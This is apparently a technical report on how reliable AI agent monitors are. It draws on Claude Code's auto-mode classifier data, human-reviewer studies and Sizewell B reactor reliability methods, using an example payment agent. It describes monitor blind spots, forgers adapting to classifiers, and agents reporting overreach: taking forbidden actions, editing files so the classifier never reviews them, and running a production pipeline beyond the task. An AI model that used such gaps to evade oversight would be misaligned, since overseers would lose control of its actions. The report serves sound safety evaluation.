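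Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models rate actions they have just generated more leniently than the same actions presented separately. Tests on fixed examples can therefore overstate a monitor's reliability when the same model acts and monitors.

The owner therefore needs to know how often monitor A misses a harmful payment that the agent proposes, and how often monitor B misses the harmful payments that A missed. Multiplying these two rates gives the joint miss rate. If A misses 10% of harmful payments, B may miss at most half of those to stay within the 5% limit. Without the other layer, the limit is 0.05%, and B may miss at most one in 200 of the harmful payments that A missed.

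### An experiment to measure shared misses

At 20 harmful payments a year, normal operation would take 50 years to supply 1,000 cases. The owner can collect them sooner in a test:

1. Prepare harmful and harmless test invoices. The people who make them record the correct decision, so that no model's errors enter the answer key.
2. Run the current agent on the invoices with a simulated bank, and keep every harmful payment it proposes.
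3. Send each proposal to both monitors separately, with the prompts, context and records they use in operation. B must receive the cases that A blocks as well as those A misses.
4. Count the verdicts in the table below.
5. Repeat step 3 with the harmless payments to find how many false blocks the pair produces.

The numbers in brackets are an invented result for 1,000 harmful proposals.

| | B blocks | B misses | Total |
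|---|---|---|---|
| A blocks | a (830) | b (70) | a + b (900) |
| A misses | c (70) | d (30) | c + d (100) |
| Total | a + c (900) | b + d (100) | n (1,000) |

B's miss rate among the payments that A missed is d / (c + d), or 30%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 40%. If the monitors' misses were independent, both would have missed about ten of the same payments instead of 30. The joint miss rate is d / n, or 3%, and the owner can be 95% confident that it is below about 4.1%. That upper bound leaves roughly one percentage point of the 5% limit for outages and fallback failures.

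Only monitor A's misses help estimate how often monitor B shares them. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, the owner needs about 96 misses by A. Getting that many takes about 960 harmful proposals if A misses 10% of them, and about 9,600 if A is better and misses only 1%.

Checking only the joint limit of 5% requires fewer cases, but a good pair often fails a small test. In a test of 300 proposals, a pair passes if it jointly misses at most eight, so a pair with a true joint miss rate of 3% would pass less than half the time. With 1,000 proposals, it may miss up to 38, and the same pair would pass more than 90% of the time. If the agent proposes to pay a fifth of the harmful invoices, getting 1,000 proposals requires 5,000 harmful invoices. Checking the 0.05% limit requires 6,000 proposals, and therefore 30,000 harmful invoices.

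These calculations treat the cases as independent. A thousand variations on 100 forgeries may provide little more information than the original 100, so the test needs many kinds of harmful payment. The owner should also repeat the test when the agent or a monitor changes.

With three or more monitors, the owner should count the payments that get past all of them, because that number can't be calculated from results for pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 (5.2%) that no model solved. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval for the observed share runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

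Between full tests, the owner can use a check from Gorbett and colleagues that needs no answer key. Each monitor separately assesses two opposite statements, such as "the company has already paid this invoice" and "the company has not yet paid this invoice". If both monitors accept both statements, they share an error. The check finds only shared errors that produce contradictions. It found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, when the researchers used the models' own answers and corrected for their tendency to say yes.

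### What each kind of second check removes

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar agents, recommends human review, rule-based checks and models with different training lineages. For the payment agent, these and a separate source of evidence compare as follows:

| Second check | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes it can leave | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
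| A model from another provider | One provider's outages, updates and model faults | Similar training, difficult cases, wrong records | Up to 200,000 more model calls and 800 more false blocks a year |
| The same model with other evidence | A wrong entry in the supplier register | The model's blind spots, the provider's outages | Access to another record, and delays when records conflict |
| A rule engine | Errors of judgement by language models | Wrong records, gaps in the written policy | Staff time to maintain rules and handle exceptions |
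| A person | Model faults, and wrong records if the person checks elsewhere | A misleading summary or the same wrong record | About five minutes per payment |

Using a model from another provider is the easiest option to install but has the weakest evidence behind it. It is worth paying for if the experiment shows that the new model catches many of the problems the first one misses, or if the owner is mainly worried about outages.

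Other evidence, such as a telephone confirmation from the supplier, helps only if the sources share no common origin. He and Yu describe two services that look independent but query the same database.

A rule engine takes little compute. For harms that fixed rules can detect, such as duplicate payments, it should usually come before a second language model.

Human review is the most expensive option. Checking all 200,000 payments would take about 16,700 hours a year, the work of roughly ten full-time staff. Checking only the 200 changes of bank details made each year would take 17 hours.

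People seem to err more independently than language models do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors overlapped so much that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The human figure was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three providers' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

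Both studies compare people only with other people, and models only with other models. Neither measures how often a clerk approves a payment that a model has just missed, so the owner should run the same experiment with the clerk in place of monitor B.

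## What Claude Code's classifier and human reviewers miss

Anthropic has published enough figures to tabulate how often the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode and human reviewers miss the same dangerous commands. In a study it reported in August 2026, 1,053 people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands, and the people caught very few of those the classifier missed.

### What reaches the classifier

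Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a prompt. Read-only actions and edits in the working folder then skip the classifier, except for changes to certain protected files. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including tasks that Claude passes to another agent. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

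The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's November documentation). Its first stage gives a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same text, reasons step by step and decides again. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

Anthropic excludes the agent's own explanations from the text the classifier reads because they could mislead the classifier. Anthropic also excludes tool results, so the classifier cannot follow instructions that an attacker has planted in web pages or files. A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

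When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier did worse at catching real harmful actions. A version that saw only the agent's actions had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. In the design Anthropic chose, the classifier can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

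### The price of fewer false blocks

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for each stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Harmful actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch a harmful action that the first stage passed, and it can release one that the first stage caught. Going by the table, it released about 95% of the harmless actions it received and 11% of the real harmful ones. For the payment agent, the second stage would save a clerk about 1,350 hours a year, at five minutes per blocked payment, and let through two more harmful payments.

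The 17% is nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of 8% to 30% for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 8%, nine or more misses would occur in about one sample in 40, and nine or fewer would be equally rare if it were 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

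In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A user might ask Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier would treat this as consent to overwrite the change's history on the server. Anthropic tried to correct this with new instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

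### Requests that leave the limits unstated

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting old files. Many left it unclear which jobs or files the agent could touch. Of 142 actions on forbidden targets, 115 (81%) went ahead.

Of those 115 actions, 51 never reached the classifier. When the agent could not find the usual command, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode allows edits in the project folder without review, so a better classifier would not close this gap. The payment agent would have the same gap if its supplier register were a file in its working folder.

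The classifier missed 70% of the forbidden actions it examined and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks deliberately place permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks with newer models (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. But across the three coding agents they tested, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so the classifier had no way of knowing those rules.

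The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only one person's files for one project. On the same recorded actions, the classifier's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. The starting figure is 67% instead of 54% because the classifier's verdicts vary between runs, with the same 24 actions producing 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions. A single run of a small test can therefore mislead an owner.

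Clear limits also reduced the number of demands. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the scope statements, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the statements were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and an owner writing such rules would probably forget some.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much more a checker misses without tool results, using nine models in a common procedure. When the scope was stated, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. For job cancellations, where the command may contain only a number, misses fell from 60% to 4%. A payment monitor can get this benefit without reading hostile text if the monitor itself looks up the supplier's account in the register.

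### One dangerous command among routine prompts

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

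Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked six. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Person blocks | Person approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier misses | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands (11.0%). If each command had also needed the tester's approval, 110 (10.4%) would still have run. The testers blocked 13.6% of all commands but only 5.2% of those the classifier missed.

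If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, which suggests that commands that were hard for the classifier were also hard for people, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. But this dependence explains little of the poor result. The testers approved most dangerous commands of every kind, so even 16 catches would have lowered the joint miss rate only to 9.5%.

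Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used. If there were only ten, the classifier's 116 misses could all be of the same command, and the 5.2% would then describe only how people reacted to that command. Treating the 116 misses as separate cases gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, which is too narrow if many were repeats.

The testers' false-block rate is also unknown, and someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would have scored just as well. People reject only 3% of prompts in real use, which suggests that the testers noticed some of the danger, but the two settings are hard to compare.

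The study also compared the classifier with testers who were approving commands for a project they didn't own. A user who asks for old files to be deleted knows which ones still matter, while the classifier can only infer it. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous no matter who asked for them, so the study gave people no chance to use such knowledge.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains such a decline by treating attention as a limited supply that every request uses some of. A guard that requests approval for five actions may therefore protect better than one that requests it for 300, because by the 300th request the reviewer is approving out of habit.

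The 97% approval rate in real use is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because if one action in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.99%. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so the same people do push back when they can judge what they are shown.

A command is often hard to judge from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

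Developers who are skilled or cautious in other work do not seem to be more careful with these prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The developers were describing their own habits, so the true shares could be higher.

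*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be supervising by interrupting instead of by approving each action. An interruption can correct a wrong approach, but it prevents a harmful command only if the user is watching when the agent proposes it.

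### A person called in after a block

Claude Code brings in a person after repeated blocks, and users can also approve a blocked action from a list. In both cases, the person sees only actions the classifier has blocked. If the classifier misses an action it should have blocked, no one is prompted to review it, and it doesn't count towards the number of blocks that brings in a person.

At the study's 11% miss rate and the 0.4% false-block rate from March, the payment agent's classifier would miss 2.2 of the 20 harmful payments a year. The clerk who handles blocked payments would receive the other 17.8, along with about 800 harmless ones. The clerk can reduce the harm from false blocks but can't stop the 2.2 missed payments, which have already gone through. Releasing any of the 17.8 would increase the number of harmful payments executed.

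*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows how often human reviewers might approve actions that go beyond the assigned task. In one part of the experiment, 44 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. A model let eight actions run and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. Another 34 people, who decided on all 18 actions without a model's help, approved those seven 40% of the time. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not make people stricter.

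If the clerk released 46% of the harmful payments that reached the queue, another 8.2 would go through each year. Including the classifier's misses, 10.4 of the 20 harmful payments would go through. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a trained clerk. Yan's seven actions included harmless-looking ones, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 84% of this group approved. Without that action, the 46% falls to 40%. The clerk would also see only about three blocked payments per working day, while the testers saw 50 prompts in a session. But only one blocked payment in 46 would be harmful, so releasing payments could still become a habit.

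The owner can make releasing a blocked payment harder than approval. For example, if the supplier's account has changed, the gateway can require the supplier to confirm by telephone before it releases the payment. To catch what the classifier misses, a person has to review payments it has passed, or decide on certain kinds of payment regardless of its output.

### Comparing the results with a safety target

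Anthropic doesn't claim a SIL for auto mode, and its tests concern coding, but the SIL 1 limit of 10% and the payment agent's limits still give a sense of scale. The intervals below are calculated as if the cases were independent.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| 1,053 commands in the tester study | 11.0% | 9% to 13% |
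| 52 real harmful actions | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| 24 forbidden actions under unclear requests | 54% | 33% to 74% |

Only the miss rate for synthetic thefts is clearly below 10%. None of the four rates meets the payment agent's 5% limit with the independent layer, and even the lowest is more than 100 times the 0.05% limit without it. These rates cover only the classifier, before adding misses from outages, unreviewed file edits and mistaken releases.

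The classifier has improved since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and Anthropic then gave it more information about the project it protects. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, so an update can create new gaps even when it lowers the overall miss rate.

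Another result is weaker evidence about the monitor than it appears. None of 720 attempts to steer Claude through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, but even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one success would be expected in 720 attempts. The agent itself resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that its instructions present as a normal part of testing.

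### Habitual approval and careful review

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The evidence is strong for people who click through prompts. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, and only an extreme bias in the choice of commands could reverse that result. Data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

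Yet in the same announcement, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. The two positions are compatible if careful review catches far more than habitual approval, but none of Anthropic's published tests measures careful review.

Some customers follow this advice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same before Claude's comments on a colleague's code are posted. Both use auto mode for most other work, so they have few decisions to make.

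Reviewers who pay attention may still miss problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or misread evidence that did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading a detailed record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A reviewer needs evidence that would look different if the action were harmful, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call.

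The earlier allocation for the payment agent credited one human review with a PFD of 0.1, but the testers' PFD was 0.86. At that rate, a review would leave 17 of the 20 harmful payments for the monitor to catch, and the monitor's own limit would rise only from 0.0005 to 0.0006. The owner should therefore give routine approval no credit.

A more selective human review could earn some credit for catching what the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 11% and the layer may miss 5%, the clerk must catch at least 55% of the classifier's misses, roughly ten times the share that the testers caught. For example, the clerk could confirm every changed account by telephone, whatever the classifier decides, with a fixed rule for duplicate invoices. To test the clerk, the owner could slip in one dummy forgery a month, chosen from those the classifier missed in testing, and have someone play the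 supplier on the telephone. If the clerk caught all 12 in a year, the owner could be 95% confident that the clerk misses fewer than 22% of such forgeries, well within the 45% allowed.

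## How the Sizewell B reactor's protection software was shown to be reliable

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to be far more reliable than a clerk, for whom a dozen dummy forgeries may be enough of a test. In the early 1990s, British inspectors had to decide what evidence would show that Sizewell B's software-based protection system was reliable enough.

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, has two protection systems, and either one can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its four redundant channels run identical copies of the program. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. A minister told the British Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones (Hansard, 1989).

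### What the software had to achieve

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the PFD required of the two systems together as 10⁻⁷. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by a study group that advised the government's Health and Safety Commission, gives the separate requirements as 0.001 for the primary system and 0.0001 for the secondary. The product of the two is 10⁻⁷, but multiplying them is valid only if the systems fail independently. *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that common-cause failures, rather than random ones, limited the reliability claimed for the systems.

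The regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), judged in 1991 that the operator could claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0001 at best for protection software. To claim that figure, the operator had to meet every part of a demanding "special case procedure", and any shortfall would weaken the claim. The inspectors considered a PFD of 0.00001 impracticable to demonstrate with the methods of the time.

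The safety case for Sizewell B made the more modest claim of 0.001. NII wanted evidence of higher reliability than the plant strictly needed, because the evidence was uncertain. Analysts could find the minimum the plant needed by varying the software's assumed reliability in a model of the whole plant and seeing how much the total risk changed.

### Reading the code and running it

Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that NII would not consent to the software's use until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectors asked for excellence of production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing.

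Nuclear Electric's assessment of the software took about as much effort as developing it. Part of the assessment was static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers this work and cites MALPAS, one of the main analysis tools. Such tools could handle only some features of a programming language, so engineers often had to translate a program first, and the translation could introduce errors. Littlewood and colleagues cite evidence from Sizewell that experts who read code can be very effective at finding faults, though different review techniques find different types of fault.

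The other part was to run the system on simulated reactor faults. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a programme for the second half of 1992 that used representative equipment and a test rig from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Each test took about five minutes on average.

NII relied mainly on qualitative evidence of how engineers had specified, built and checked the software, rather than treating such tests as a definitive measurement of reliability. Littlewood and colleagues wanted the evidence to include a measured reliability as well. They also advised against neural networks in high-integrity systems, because the networks' behaviour can be unpredictable and hard to validate. An owner who uses a language model as a monitor cannot check its code line by line as Nuclear Electric's assessors could, so must rely more on testing.

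### How many tests a claim requires

Suppose the owner wants to show that a monitor misses less than a share *p* of demands. The number of tests follows in four steps:

1. A monitor that misses exactly *p* handles a random demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*.
2. It handles *n* independent demands correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A worse monitor has a smaller chance.
3. The owner chooses α, the largest acceptable chance that an inadequate monitor passes. For 99% confidence, α is 0.01.
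4. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α and solving for *n* gives

**n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)**

The table shows how many tests are needed if the monitor misses nothing, and how long the payment agent would take to produce that many real demands at 20 a year.

| PFD to demonstrate | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence | Years of real demands for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (payment agent with the independent layer) | 59 | 90 | 4.5 |
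| 0.001 (Sizewell B's primary system) | 2,995 | 4,603 | 230 |
| 0.0005 (payment agent without the layer) | 5,990 | 9,209 | 460 |
| 0.0001 (NII's limit for software) | 29,956 | 46,050 | 2,300 |

At five minutes each, 4,603 tests take 16 days of continuous running and 46,050 take 160 days. This is why Littlewood and colleagues consider it feasible, at considerable expense, to demonstrate a level of 0.0001, but infeasible to demonstrate levels that are orders of magnitude better.

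A good monitor can also fail a small test by bad luck. One that misses only 1% of demands has a 40% chance of completing 90 tests without a miss. Allowing up to two misses in 165 tests gives the same 99% confidence that the PFD is below 0.05, and this monitor would then pass 77% of the time. The owner has to choose the number of permitted misses before the test, because extending a failed test until it passes would invalidate the result.

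### The limits described in 1993

Butler and Finelli examined software whose failure would crash an aircraft, with targets of around 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. Demonstrating that rate with 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or more than 500,000 years on one machine. They argued that analysing the software's internal structure does not avoid the problem, because the assumptions behind the analysis also need more testing than anyone can carry out.

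Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failure. If the observer has no other evidence and the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, then

P(no failure during a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A payment monitor that has let no bad payments through in its first year would have an even chance of doing the same in its second, and only a 1 in 101 chance of doing so for the next 100 years. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with evidence from design and development supports only slightly stronger claims than test results alone.

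Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure, a factor of 3.6, while the total running time rose by a factor of nearly 12. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and each causes failures less often. A team that repairs its monitor after each successful attack should expect the same pattern.

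In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini said that the reliability that can be claimed for software depends on the system and on how much evidence its owner can collect, rejecting the common reading that they had set a numerical limit for all software. They also cited the UK EPR, a later reactor design whose protection system needed a PFD of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, NII's successor, resolved its concerns about that design after the companies lowered the reliability claims for the computer systems and added a non-computerised safety system.

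### What the test formula assumes about an AI monitor

The formula is valid only if the test cases occur in the same proportions as real demands. May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress that simulated inputs must be physically plausible and also follow the distribution met in operation. Engineers know a reactor's possible faults and their frequencies well, but nobody has comparable knowledge of an agent. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of forgeries and 20% of duplicate payments. On a test set of 95% forgeries and 5% duplicates, it misses about 2% overall and meets the 5% limit. If a quarter of real harmful payments are duplicates and the rest are forgeries, it misses 5.75% and exceeds the limit.

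Real cases would avoid this problem, but they are scarce. Even if Claude Code's classifier had caught all 52 real harmful actions that Anthropic tested it on, that would have shown only that its miss rate was below 5.6%, with 95% confidence. Owners therefore need synthetic cases, whose proportions depend on what their writers choose to include.

The tests must also be independent of each other, so variations on one forged invoice do not count as separate tests. Real demands can be dependent too, since a forger who gets one invoice through will probably send more like it.

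Every test needs a known correct answer. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that faster computers had made long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the expected answers had become more important. If 1% of the payments labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect monitor would allow them and appear to miss 1% of demands, which is 20 times the stricter target. Labelling harmful payments as harmless is more dangerous, because it hides the monitor's real misses. A language model that writes the labels will make this error if it has the same blind spot as the monitor.

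The system in operation must be the one that passed the test. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw only one way to regain confidence, which was to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. An update to a language model can change its verdict on any input. With monthly updates and retesting after each one, the payment monitor would need 1,080 tests a year for the weaker target and about 110,000 for the stricter one. Repeating the same cases is easy, but developers who see the results will gradually fit the monitor to those cases, so the owner needs new ones.

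A good record of past updates helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of its *n* previous uses, an observer with no other evidence should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After five successful updates, that probability is 86%.

The last assumption, that no opponent adapts to the monitor, holds for reactor faults but not for invoices that forgers design to get past checks. If a monitor missed 1% of forgery styles, a forger who tried 69 of them would have an even chance of finding one that works. The forger could then use that style every time, and the miss rate could approach 100% without any change to the monitor. Ray's test with a false claim of administrator approval showed how much a single phrase can weaken a judge.

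More tests of the same kind cannot remove these doubts. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that real demands differ so much from the tests that the monitor would miss them all, the expected miss rate is at least 1%, no matter how many tests the monitor has passed.

### What Apollo Research measured

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 language models as monitors. The researchers had a model insert failures into real coding sessions to create 2,904 test cases. The failures were exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unwanted deletions and other security problems. Each monitor read the whole session and scored the severity of the failure from 1 to 10.

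Of the monitors in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the cases best, with a correlation of 0.90, and GPT-5.5's scores were closest to the reference scores, with an average error of 0.90 points. Averaging the two models' scores slightly improved both results, to a correlation of 0.91 and an average error of 0.85 points.

These measures suit a team that reviews finished sessions and wants to read the worst ones first, which is the use Apollo Research had in mind. They do not provide a PFD. A monitor that gave all 45 cases of the highest severity a score of 1 and scored every other case perfectly would have an average error of only 0.14 points. If the other cases were spread evenly over scores 1 to 9, its ranking correlation would be about 0.92. It would beat all 16 models on both measures while missing every catastrophe.

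To calculate a miss rate, the owner has to choose a score at which the monitor blocks. In one case, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline and made changes that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it a 7, Claude Opus 4.8 a 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 2, so of these three, only GPT-5.5 would have caught it with a threshold of 7. Apollo Research recommended no threshold and left yes-or-no results for a later publication. Even if a monitor had caught all 45 of the most severe cases, this would have shown only that its miss rate for that group was below 6.4%, with 95% confidence.

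The reference scores also came from language models, which were told what failure the researchers had inserted. These scores matched the researchers' own judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, which is still compatible with an error rate of almost 5%. A monitor therefore scores well by agreeing with other models, a circularity that Apollo Research calls its most important caveat. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely than any monitor agreed with the reference.

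### Adding a second monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood's work on Sizewell B later led to a way of claiming higher reliability for a pair of systems than testing can show for either one. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system that either of two channels can make safe. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously, however long it runs.

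Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The result follows in three steps:

1. The system cannot fail if B is perfect, so it fails only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
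3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, not about a particular demand. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

**P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B**

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that the probability of two ordinary monitors both missing a case is higher than the product of their miss rates, because some cases are hard for both. The result that uses p_B avoids this problem because p_B is not a miss rate.

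Assessors know neither probability exactly, and the same doubt can affect both. For example, a misunderstanding of what counts as harmful could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for such shared causes, which gives a bound of roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With that value, assessors could not claim a PFD below 10⁻⁵ for any pair of channels, a hundred times the 10⁻⁷ needed at Sizewell B.

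For the payment agent, A could be a classifier and B a small rule engine in the gateway. The rules can cover only harms that a program can determine from reliable records:

| Harm | Rule | What the rule can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a forger's account | The account must match the supplier register | A forged entry in the register |
| Second payment of an invoice | Each supplier's invoice number can be used once | The same bill under a new number |
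| Payment above the agreed price | The total must not exceed the order | An inflated order |
| Payment after the user withdraws access | The permission must still be valid | A withdrawal that nobody recorded |
| Payment for work never done | None | Every case |

Suppose the classifier misses 10% of each kind of harmful payment, and the owner thinks there is a 2% chance that the rule engine is imperfect. Suppose C is 0.001, mostly because of possible errors in the supplier register. Of the 20 harmful payments a year, 15 are of kinds that the rules cover.

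| Harmful payments | Calculation | Largest PFD |
|---|---|---|
| 15 that the rules cover | 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 5 that need judgement | Classifier alone | 0.1 |
| All 20 | 0.75 × 0.003 + 0.25 × 0.1 | 0.027 |

The pair meets the limit of 0.05 and leaves 0.023 for outages and fallback failures, provided the independent layer does not depend on the same register. It cannot meet 0.0005, because the five payments that need judgement contribute 0.025 alone. A better rule engine would help the owner little, but halving the classifier's misses on those five payments would reduce the total to about 0.015.

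Sizewell B's secondary system has a similar limit because it covers only the more frequent faults. The reactor relies on the primary system alone for the rarest faults, which is easier to accept because they hardly ever occur. The payment agent's owner, however, cannot assume that harms the rules don't cover are rare.

The 2% is a degree of belief that the rule engine is imperfect. The engine is either perfect or not, so if it has a fault, payments that trigger the fault will get past it every time. By the formula for development methods, the owner could justify 2% from experience alone only with a record of 48 similar rule engines that all proved perfect. A formal proof that the program obeys its rules can provide stronger evidence, but the rules themselves may be wrong. One dangerous failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then require a complete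 replacement for B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel.

### The evidence an owner should present

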